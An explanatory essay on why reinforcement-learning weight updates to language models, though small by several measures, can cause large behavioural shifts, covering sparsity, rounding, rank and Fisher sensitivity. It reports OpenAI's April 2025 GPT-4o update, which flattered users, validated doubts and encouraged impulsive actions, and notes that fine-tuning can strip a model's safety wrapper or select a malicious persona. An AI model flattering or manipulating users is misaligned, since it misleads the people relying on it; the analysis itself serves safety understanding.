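# Why small weight updates can still cause large or dangerous behavioral change

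## What counts as a small weight update, and why it is read as a shallow change

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. It computes those probabilities from its weights, which are billions of stored numbers. Developers train a model in stages, each of which changes the weights, and the weight update is the difference between the weights before and after a stage. When the stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model is rewarded for its own output, the update often looks small. Some readers infer that RL must then be a superficial change that gives the model a new manner but leaves it otherwise the same. This inference, the shallow reading, depends heavily on the word "small", which people apply to updates in at least four senses.

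### How training changes a model

Most weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The model repeatedly multiplies vectors (lists of numbers) by these matrices to get new vectors. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a running vector for each token through a series of layers. Each layer computes a result from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds it back in. The vector's values, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

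A direction is a fixed vector in activation space along which some property of the text or the model's state varies. Researchers take a reading by measuring how far the residual stream points in that direction. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a direction for "evil" that becomes active before the model gives an evil response, so researchers can use the reading to predict the kind of response the model will give.

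Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Many models train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. A pretrained model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which also had later training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

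Everything after pretraining goes by the name of post-training, and it has two main tools. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses fixed example answers. For prompts $x_i$ with example answers $y_i$, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) writes the quantity to minimize as

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Minimizing it makes each example answer more probable, token by token. In RL the model writes the answers itself. Something then scores them, either a second model trained on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the result. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the basic direction of change as

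$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot R(y)\Big].$$

The logarithm is the same as in SFT, but here the model $\pi_\theta$ generates the text $y$, and the reward $R(y)$ multiplies each answer's contribution to the update. Answers with a high reward therefore become more probable, and answers with zero reward contribute nothing.

The size of the change in a model's outputs needs a measure of its own, and the usual one is KL divergence. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, give the formula:

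$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

KL divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. If the reference model gave "yes" and "no" even odds and the trained model says "yes" nine times in ten, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. Many RL recipes subtract a multiple of this number from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. KL divergence describes only the model's outputs, so it is separate from the four senses of "small", which all concern the update itself.

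### Four senses of "small"

**Few weights changed.** Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as the share of weights with the same value before and after training. A sparse update does not make a sparse model, since the unchanged weights are still in use. The share also depends on what counts as "the same". Most of these models keep their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the fractional part, so the gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the number. Between 1 and 2 the gap is 1/128. Near 0.01 it is about 0.00006, and a much smaller change is lost to rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, which would let a weight of 0.00003 grow by a third and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use a tolerance that scales with the weight for this reason.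 They also raised the learning rate so that changes previously lost to rounding became large enough to register, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

**Low rank.** The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which the change to a matrix acts. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, limits the rank in advance by replacing a matrix $W$ with $W + AB$. $A$ has only $r$ columns and $B$ only $r$ rows, so the change has rank at most $r$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers and LoRA at rank one adjusts 8,192.

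An update can be small in norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every weight. The norm is the most common measure of parameter distance, or how far the weights moved overall.

Three possible updates to a 3-by-3 matrix show how little these properties have to do with one another:

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0&0\\0&0.3&0\\0&0&0.3\end{pmatrix}\qquad E=0.1\times\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}5&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

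| Update | Weights changed | Rank | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (diagonal) | 3 of 9 | 3 (full) | 0.52 |
| E (all equal) | 9 of 9 | 1 | 0.30 |
| F (one entry) | 1 of 9 | 1 | 5.00 |

D changes only a third of the weights, yet it affects every possible input. E changes every weight, but it only adds a tenth of the inputs' sum to each output. For the input (1, −1, 0), whose sum is zero, E has no effect, while D adds (0.3, −0.3, 0) to the output. F is as sparse and as low in rank as an update can be, but it has by far the largest norm of the three.

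Real updates can also be small by one measure and large by another. Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary RL, with every weight trainable, produces something like D, in which relatively few weights change but the change to each matrix is almost full-rank. LoRA, which limits the update to a low rank, produces something like E. So "RL changes few weights" and "RL needs only a low-rank change" are separate findings about different training runs. LoRA's success shows that a low-rank update is enough to raise the reward, but it doesn't show what RL does without that limit.

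An update can be "full rank" even if few of its parts matter. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces. Strict rank counts every piece that is not exactly zero, including the thousands of faint ones that rounding errors alone can create, while effective rank counts only the pieces that matter. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites extensive work that locates the reasoning gains from RL mainly in the strongest piece, called the rank-one component. That is compatible with the nearly full strict rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, provided that this one piece produces most of the update's effect.

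**Few bits.** An update can also be small because it takes few bits to specify. Morris and colleagues tested an extreme case, a variant of LoRA in which all the adapted matrices share a handful of trainable numbers, and fixed random matrices spread their effect across the network. With 13 such numbers, 26 bytes in all, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. SFT, also training 13 numbers, reached 83 percent. The update has a rank of at most two in each matrix, but it can change every weight in the matrices it adapts.

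*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) formalises the idea by defining a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to that model's weights. Nobody can compute this length exactly, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper bound. The pretrained models in the paper's experiments scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the largest of them to 72.2 percent. Such a program can contain a small adapter, compressed training examples or just a compressed prompt. In the case the paper plots in most detail, the best of the very shortest programs were prompts, which change no weights.

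An update can also be small in bits but large by every other measure. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that the GSM8K training data contains about 30 million bits, while their smallest model has about 3 billion weights. Fine-tuning on that data might change nearly all the weights, but anyone with the original model, the data and the training script could reproduce the result. The update therefore contains little more information than the data.

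### Few training examples

People often confuse these four senses with a fifth, that the training used few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues list it among the standard arguments that adaptation is superficial, and their main example is a 2023 result that 1,000 examples are enough to train a pretrained model to follow instructions well. The number of examples limits how many bits the update can hold, but not how far the weights move, because a developer can repeat the same hundred examples at a high learning rate for as long as they like.

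An RL run can generate huge amounts of text and still take in very little information. Morris and colleagues point out that the model writes the text itself, so only the rewards give it new information. With pass-or-fail scoring, $k$ attempts at a problem yield at most $k$ bits. Their GSM8K runs used 7,500 problems, with 4 attempts at each and three passes through the set. That makes 90,000 pass-or-fail rewards, which carry at most about 11 kilobytes of information.

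### The shallow reading, step by step

Put as strongly as possible, the shallow reading runs like this:

1. RL makes only a small update to a pretrained model.
2. A small update leaves most of the pretrained computation intact and mainly changes which parts of it come into use.
3. A model's aims, so far as it has any, belong to that computation. After RL they are therefore mostly the aims that pretraining gave it.

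The argument is appealing because pretraining uses trillions of tokens, and it would be odd if a few kilobytes of pass-or-fail results could build a new set of goals from nothing.

Step 3 requires distinguishing between changed responses, dispositions and motives, which discussions of fine-tuning often fail to do. A changed response is a different answer to one prompt. A changed disposition is a different tendency over a class of prompts, as when a model that used to refuse dangerous requests starts to comply with most of them. A changed motive is a difference in what the model tends to bring about across situations, including unfamiliar ones where it has to find new means. The last is close to what *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls agency, which it describes as having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences, and acting to get the preferred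 outcome. The paper adds that the term has no well-established definition.

Each step needs a different kind of evidence. Comparing weights before and after training can support or undermine only step 1. Step 2 is about the link between weights and computation, so it depends on the mathematics of that link and on experiments that make a small weight change, by hand or by training, and measure how much of the model's behavior changes. Step 3 needs tests of what a model pursues across varied situations.

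None of the works in this section asserts all three steps, though several come close to one of them. Zhu and colleagues state the puzzle behind step 1 when they describe RL as "a high-cost, high-gain process that relies on surprisingly minimal weight modification". They then argue that the sparsity is partly an artifact of number formats, which weakens step 1 if "small" means that few weights change. They also found that RL left the strongest rank-one pieces of the pretrained matrices largely in place, while SFT disturbed them, which supports step 2. Mukherjee and colleagues claim much less than readers sometimes think. They mention earlier findings that RL preserves pretrained capabilities better than SFT does, and suggest that this is "possibly" because it changes fewer weights. This suggestion is about the model's capabilities and does not extend to its aims.

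The clearest research statement of step 2 comes from an older paper, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly and then fine-tuned them. One model could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string, and its new task was to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding a constant. Jain and colleagues call this kind of addition a wrapper, and they found that fine-tuning typically produced one whenever a relevant ability already existed. Pruning a few weights or neurons was often enough to bring the old behavior back. These were toy models, with a partial check on models trained on simple children's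 stories, and the fine-tuning used low learning rates. Based on these results, the researchers warned that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper while fine-tuning it for something unrelated.

For full-sized models, step 2 usually appears as a claim about knowledge. *LIMA* (2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. Morris and colleagues suggest something similar as "one theory" of how 13 numbers can be enough. The model may already have the knowledge and need only a change of style, for instance toward longer answers. Their tests covered only mathematics.

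Lambert has some sympathy for this family of views and compares the pretrained model to a racing car's chassis, from which a good team extracts more speed over a season. But Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. Pretrained models trained with RL on some math problems learn to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. Post-training has also grown. DeepSeek R1, the model that made this kind of RL famous, used only about 5 percent of its compute for post-training, and the share has risen at the leading labs since then. Lambert now expects the view that post-training only draws out what is already there to hold only for lighter recipes.

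On aims, Marks and colleagues come closest to step 3. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. In support, they cite a view common among some developers that "little fundamentally new is learned during post-training", though they say it is very poorly understood whether this is true. One study they cite found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while another found that small models seemed to learn chess from scratch. They expect the view to hold less well as post-training grows, although in their experience the heavier post-training of 2025 did not make their account a worse guide to how assistants behave.

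Their argument depends on how models generalize and which internal representations they reuse, not on the size of the weight update. It is also less reassuring than step 3 makes it seem. If pretraining supplies many characters with different goals, then "the aims that pretraining gave it" include those of malicious characters as well as helpful ones, and the outcome depends on which character post-training selects. Selecting one character from a million takes only 20 bits, less than two of Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers can hold.

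## How far the weights and the behavior of reinforcement-trained models move

Step 1 of the shallow reading, that RL makes only a small update to a pretrained model, rests on comparisons of weights before and after training. Most later work starts from a comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, who downloaded pairs of public models, one from before a stage of training and one from after, and counted how many weights matched.

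### The first measurements

Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with only 6 to 15 percent after SFT. The changed weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in nearly every matrix. The only real exception was the layer normalization weights, a small set that rescales the activations and hardly changed. In each of the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues reported the rank of the updates, the average update to a matrix had more than 99 percent of the highest possible rank.

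Four of the ten models behind the 68.5 to 96 percent range were trained with RL in the strict sense, meaning they learned from their own outputs. These four kept between 68.5 and 86 percent of their weights unchanged. The other six, including the one at 96 percent, learned from fixed collections of better and worse answers, through methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) that researchers often group with RL.

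The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance. For most of the models, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the count with tolerances stricter than their usual 0.00001, down to 0.00000001. At the strictest tolerance, the share barely changes for DeepSeekMath 7B, from 68.5 to 68.1 percent. But it falls from 80.8 to 52.5 percent for a math model trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and to 71.8 percent for the model with the 96 percent figure. In those two models, about a quarter of all the weights had changed by amounts too small to count at the usual tolerance.

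Mukherjee and colleagues then looked for the cause. Penalizing KL divergence from the starting model made almost no difference (69.8 percent of weights were unchanged with the penalty, 68.8 percent without), but the training data mattered a lot. SFT on the model's own correct answers left about 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent unchanged. So the share of weights that change seems to depend on how likely the training text already was under the model, and only indirectly on whether the method is RL or SFT. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that the ranges for RL and SFT overlap. One SFT model in their sample had 60 percent of its weights unchanged, and one RL model had 47 percent unchanged.

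### Retraining only the weights that changed

If most weights stay the same, training might be able to ignore them. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by marking every weight that changed in a finished run, then repeating the run from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but with all the other weights frozen. With PRIME, an RL method, the second model solved 72.2 percent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 69.8 percent for the first. With DPO, the second model averaged 41.9 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 40.3 percent for the first.

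The two versions also ended up with similar weights. Within the usual tolerance, 90.5 percent of the weights matched for PRIME and 94 percent for DPO, and every weight matched at a looser tolerance of 0.0001. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the weights outside the subnetwork play little part in training.

Freezing them clearly did no harm, but the match in the weights is weaker evidence than it seems because the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was only 0.0000005 in these runs. At that rate, a weight needs roughly 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001, so many weights could hardly have differed by more. The researchers also needed a complete run to know which weights to keep, so the experiment does not show that anyone could have identified them beforehand.

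### How rounding makes an update look sparse

Zhu and colleagues repeated the count on newer models, treating two values as equal only if bfloat16 stores them identically. They found 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6 to 19 percent after SFT. The lowest RL figures, 36 and 38 percent, come from two versions of a small model that Nvidia trained on a mixture of math, code, science and logic puzzles.

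Most of these models differ from the ones in the earlier study, which could account for part of the gap. But two of them also appear in the sample of Wu and colleagues, who used the older fixed tolerance. In DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, 77 percent of weights are unchanged under the fixed tolerance and 54 percent under the bfloat16 test. In DeepCoder, a coding model of the same size, the shares are 70 and 46 percent. For these two models, switching to the bfloat16 test alone roughly doubles the share of weights that count as changed.

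Even an exact comparison of stored values misses most of what training does. A typical RL run keeps two copies of the model. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, updates a "master" copy in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing than bfloat16. The software rounds that copy to bfloat16 before the model generates text, so a change to a master weight affects the model's output only once it is large enough to alter the rounded value.

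Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured gradients and weight changes in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99 percent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Their rule of thumb is that a change must exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to survive rounding. The runs used Adam, the usual optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.000003. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so it moves most weights by about the learning rate at each step, whether their gradients are large or small.

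A weight of 0.02 has to change by about 0.02/256, or 0.00008, before the change registers. At 0.000003 per step, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction. If the weight starts precisely on a bfloat16 value, the exact distance to the rounding boundary is 0.000061, or about 20 steps. Until then the stored weight looks unchanged, even though the optimizer has moved it at every step. A weight of 0.0005 needs a change of only 0.000002, so it can register after a single step.

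Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found the same pattern in a 30-billion-parameter model under five kinds of RL. They also rounded the weights from one of these runs to several number formats and counted how many stored values changed from one synchronization to the next:

| Format | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.5% |
| float16 | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |

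The training was the same in every row, so whether the update appears to change nearly all the weights or fewer than one in a thousand depends only on the format used to view it. These figures are for single steps, so they can't be compared with the 68.5 to 96 percent that Mukherjee and colleagues found over whole runs. Over a run, small changes add up in the float32 copy, and many more of them cross a rounding boundary.

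The most direct test is to train in float32 instead of the coarser bfloat16. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor*. The float32 models' updates were not sparse, but the models performed identically to those trained in bfloat16. This result, along with Zhu and colleagues' runs at a higher learning rate, which lost most of their sparsity, shows that RL does not need sparse updates to work and that Mukherjee and colleagues were wrong to describe most weights as untouched during training.

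But rounding can't be the whole explanation. A run of several hundred steps is long enough for a weight of 0.02 to make 26 steps in one direction. If its stored value is still the same at the end, the steps must have been very small or mostly canceled out. Zhu and colleagues also argue that something other than the number format must determine which weights move consistently, since the software they used accumulates changes in float32. They call precision an amplifier of the sparsity rather than its cause.

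Some of the difference between sparse RL updates and dense SFT updates may also come from the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL typically uses lower learning rates than SFT because large steps make it unstable. In their experiments, training broke down at learning rates above about 0.000005.

After these corrections, "RL moves the weights only a little" is still a good description of what the optimizer does, but "RL changes few weights" is not. At the learning rate in the example, even a weight that moved in the same direction at each of 400 steps would travel only about 0.0012, or 6 percent of 0.02.

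Other work also supports the finding that updates are nearly full rank. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates from every training method they tried. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* reports that the strongest rank-one piece of an RL update is notably large, but the many weaker pieces together account for almost all of the update's squared size. The weaker pieces also shrink in a regular pattern, which the paper takes as a sign that they come from training rather than random noise.

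### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues explain where RL changes the weights with what they call the three-gate theory. Each "gate" is a constraint on the update.

The KL anchor limits how far the model can move in one step. In RL the model learns from its own outputs, so a step shifts probability among answers it might already have given, whereas SFT can pull it toward text it would almost never write. Many algorithms also clip the change in each token's probability, which has a similar effect even without a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a small step changes the output probabilities by at most $K$ nats of KL divergence, the change $\Delta W$ to any one matrix obeys approximately

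$$\|\Delta W\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}},$$

where $\|\Delta W\|$ is the norm and $\mu$ is the lowest curvature among the directions in which the step moves, that is, how sharply the outputs respond to movement there. The bound is for a single step, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, took over 8,000 of them. It also becomes looser as the curvature falls: a quarter of the curvature allows twice the movement.

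The model's geometry determines the direction of each update. A pretrained weight matrix has a few very strong rank-one components and many weak ones. On this theory, RL updates avoid the strong components and follow low-curvature directions, where the weights can move without dramatically changing behavior.

Precision then acts as a filter. Where RL makes only tiny changes, bfloat16 rounds them away, and the stored update looks sparse.

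Several kinds of evidence support the geometry gate. Zhu and colleagues found that RL leaves the strong pieces largely in place, while SFT disturbs them. The pattern also held for models trained with RL to search the web or fix software. *ISO* (2026) compares two models derived from the same Qwen2.5-14B base. The strengths of the rank-one pieces stayed several orders of magnitude closer to the base model's after RL than after SFT, although the models also differed in their data and training procedures.

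Zhu and colleagues defined a weight matrix's principal weights as the largest entries in its low-rank approximation. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict and weights close to zero more often. Rounding partly explains the second result, since a small weight needs a smaller change to register. They also froze the weights that were both principal and large and trained the remaining 70 percent or so, which closely reproduced an ordinary run. Training only the principal weights, which made up half of the total, gave the worst results.

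Zhu and colleagues scrambled some of the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing what it computes, then trained it. In two of its attention layers, which move information between tokens, they rotated one matrix and rotated the next to compensate, so each layer's output stayed exactly the same. The weights that training changed in these two layers overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run no more than expected by chance. In the other layers, the overlap stayed high.

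They take this as strong evidence that the pretrained weights determine where the update goes. It is also a reason not to read much into which weights change, or how many, because the two models gave the same outputs to every prompt before training, yet RL changed different entries in them. The strength of a matrix's rank-one pieces is a better measure, since a rotation leaves it unchanged.

### What low curvature would mean for the shallow reading

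The claim that RL moves weights in low-curvature directions supports step 2 of the shallow reading, that most of the pretrained computation stays intact. We would expect roughly this much intact computation if RL preserves the strongest pieces of every matrix and makes its changes where the outputs are least sensitive.

Zhu and colleagues did not measure curvature in a trained model, because doing so for long chains of reasoning would take too much computing power. They used the principal weights as a proxy because, in earlier experiments, disturbing those weights had sharply damaged a model's reasoning.

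In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) estimated a quantity closer to curvature, the Fisher value, for each weight in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A weight's Fisher value is high if a small change to that weight strongly affects the probabilities of the model's own answers. The top 1 percent of weights by Fisher value included 47 percent of the top 1 percent by gradient. A random 1 percent of weights would include only 1 percent of them.

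They then used RL to train only the 0.1 percent of weights with the highest Fisher values, about 1.7 million, and froze the rest. This produced 85 percent of the MATH500 improvement that came from training the whole model. Training random sets of the same size did much worse. They chose the weights before training, unlike Mukherjee and colleagues in their retraining experiment.

These results suggest that a tiny, unusually sensitive set of weights is enough for most of the gain, which fits poorly with the idea that RL avoids sensitive parts of the model. The two findings may still be compatible. Adam evens out step sizes, so a weight with a huge gradient moves about as far as one with a faint gradient. Most of the movement could therefore take place in insensitive weights while a few sensitive ones produce most of the gain. Neither team tested this. If this explanation is right, most of an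 update's size comes from weights that contribute little to its effect, so the size is a poor guide to the effect.

Separate RL runs from the same starting model tend to change many of the same weights, but they can change them in quite different ways. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs with different data and algorithms and found that any two shared 55 to 60 percent of all the weights that either had changed, against 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. But when Wu and colleagues compared the updates of two math models layer by layer, the updates were nearly orthogonal, so the direction of one would be almost no help in predicting the direction of the other. Averaging the weights of two RL models also lowered their accuracy on grade-school math, while averaging two SFT models raised it.

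### Small updates beside large changes in behavior

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest case where changes in both weights and behavior have been documented. DeepSeek made it by applying RL directly to its pretrained V3 model, without SFT first. Mukherjee and colleagues counted 86 percent of its weights as unchanged. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent during training. The model also began to mix languages and write answers that were hard to read, which the reward was not designed to encourage.

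The 86 percent figure was calculated with the fixed tolerance, so the true share of unchanged weights may well be lower. The remaining 14 percent of V3's 671 billion weights is about 94 billion, more than the total in most of the other models in these studies. Still, the update was small by the measure usually cited to support the view that the training is shallow, and mathematical performance changed greatly.

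A model's weights and behavior also need not change together within a single run. Wu and colleagues followed two small models through PPO training and found that the share of changed weights rose steadily while accuracy went up and down.

The change in behavior can also look small, depending on how it is measured. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions of it trained by RL. At each token in an RL version's solutions to AIME problems, it measured how much that version's probabilities differed from the original model's. There was almost no difference at more than 83 percent of positions for one version and more than 98 percent for the other, which was trained with tighter limits on each step.

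The researchers then had the original model write solutions but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the RL model's choices. As they replaced more tokens, its accuracy rose toward the RL model's level. When they instead put a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the RL model's solutions, accuracy fell to the original model's level. In a solution of 5,000 tokens, 2 percent is 100 tokens, and a wrong choice at any of them can lead to errors in the rest of the argument.

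This gives the shallow reading some support, at least on capabilities. RL mostly shifted probability among tokens that the original model already ranked as candidates, and the original model could already produce the better solutions. But the version with looser limits also overrode some predictions that the original model had made confidently. Even rare changes in a model's choices matter to its users when those choices decide the outcome.

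RL also disturbs older abilities less than SFT does. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, RL improved a 3-billion-parameter model at math, science questions and tool use, with little change in its scores on unrelated benchmarks. SFT also improved the model on the new tasks but lowered its scores on those benchmarks. The benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions, so they would not detect a change in how a model treats its users.

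### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One such change reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, changed the model's system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage, and began a full rollback to the previous version on April 28.

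The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal to RL based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The company had expected a "fairly subtle update" and did not announce it in advance.

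In the terms of the shallow reading, this was a changed disposition, since the model's responses shifted across a wide range of conversations. It is not evidence that a small weight update had large effects, because "subtle" described the change in behavior that OpenAI expected, not the size of the weight update. OpenAI's account does not include the share of weights that changed, the norm of the update or its rank, and it does not separate the effect of RL from that of the other changes. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers cannot make the comparison that Mukherjee and colleagues made for public models.

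## The mathematics of small weight changes and large output changes

The effect of a weight update depends on its size, its direction, how sensitive the model is to changes in that direction, and how many tokens the model goes on to write. Step 2 of the shallow reading rests on the assumption that a small update leaves most of the pretrained computation intact, which accounts only for size. The numbers in this section are round values chosen for illustration, except where they come from a named experiment.

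### Updates that match their input

A layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so an update $\Delta W$ changes the layer's output by $\Delta W x$.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, each +1 or −1, and 4,096 outputs. An update moves each of the layer's 16.8 million weights up or down by 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. The update's norm is exactly 1, whichever weights go up. Each output changes by a sum of 4,096 terms, each +1/4,096 or −1/4,096. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the output typically changes by about 1/64. But if each weight goes up where its input is +1 and down where its input is −1, all the terms are positive and the output changes by 1.

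The matched update moves the output 64 times as far as the random one, although both have the same norm and change every weight by the same magnitude. For a layer of width $d$, the ratio is $\sqrt{d}$. The matched update is also rank one, since every row repeats the same pattern or its negative.

The gap widens if only one direction in the output matters, for instance the direction that separates refusing from complying. Write $u$ for that direction, as a vector of length 1, and $\varepsilon$ for the norm of the update. The matched update

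$$\Delta W = \varepsilon\, \frac{u\,x^\top}{\|x\|}$$

moves the output by $\varepsilon\|x\|$, all of it along $u$. A random update moves the output by only about $\varepsilon\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ and spreads that over $d$ directions, which leaves about $\varepsilon\|x\|/d$ along $u$. In a layer of width 4,096, the matched update therefore moves the chosen direction about 4,096 times as far.

Gradient descent produces matched updates automatically. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, explain why. A single weight connects one input to one output, so it affects the loss only through that output, and in proportion to that input. For one training example, the update is therefore

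$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, x^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. This is a rank-one matrix that exactly matches the input that produced it.

A real training step averages over many examples, which could weaken the match between the update and the incoming vectors. Yang and colleagues found that it hardly did so in small image classifiers with layers 300 units wide. Even with large batches, the effective rank of an update stayed below 10 out of a possible 300. Adam could also weaken the match, because it normalizes its steps and keeps mainly the sign of each gradient entry. But the signs of a rank-one matrix form another rank-one matrix, and if the inputs follow a bell curve, the sign pattern still achieves about 80 percent of the perfect match.

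In a layer this wide, a typical weight is around 1/64, or 0.016. The update in the example changes each weight by about 1.6 percent of its size, but the resulting change in the output is as large as the output itself. At the RL learning rate of 0.000003 from the rounding example, a weight changes by that 1.6 percent after about 81 steps in the same direction. Yang and colleagues show that the wider the layer, the smaller the fraction by which each weight needs to change to alter the output by a given fraction. They conclude that the weights of a wide network "move only a negligible amount" when measured individually, but not when measured by the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector.

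They also describe the neural tangent parametrization, a way of setting learning rates under which a very wide network's internal features do stop changing during training. That would suit step 2 well. But individual weights hardly move in either case, so we can't tell from their small movement which kind of training took place.

The update from a whole RL run is messier than one gradient step. As the last section described, its strongest rank-one piece accounts for only a small part of its squared norm. Suppose a matched piece makes up 1 percent of the squared norm and random-looking changes make up the other 99 percent. In the layer above, the matched piece still moves the output 6.4 times as far as the random-looking changes combined.

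A matched update is also selective. Two unrelated inputs of width 4,096 overlap by only about 1/64, so a matched update changes the output for an unrelated input no more than a random update would. Someone who tested the updated model on a few ordinary prompts could easily conclude that its behavior had not changed.

### Sensitive and insensitive directions

The effect on the model's predictions also depends on which way the layer's output moves. For a small update $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

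$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)^\top\big].$$

$F$ is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. *Fisher-IRG* (Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) derives the same formula for changes to activations, and the same algebra applies to weights. The divergence is zero when there is no update. The term proportional to $\Delta\theta$ is also zero, because probabilities always sum to 1 and any gain for some tokens is a loss for others. The first remaining term is therefore quadratic in $\Delta\theta$.

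Each eigenvector of $F$ is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue gives the model's sensitivity to movement in that direction. A step of length 0.01 along a direction with eigenvalue 10,000 produces ½ × 10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5 nats. The same step along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 produces 0.0000005 nats, a million times less. Even a step of length 1 in that second direction would produce 0.005 nats.

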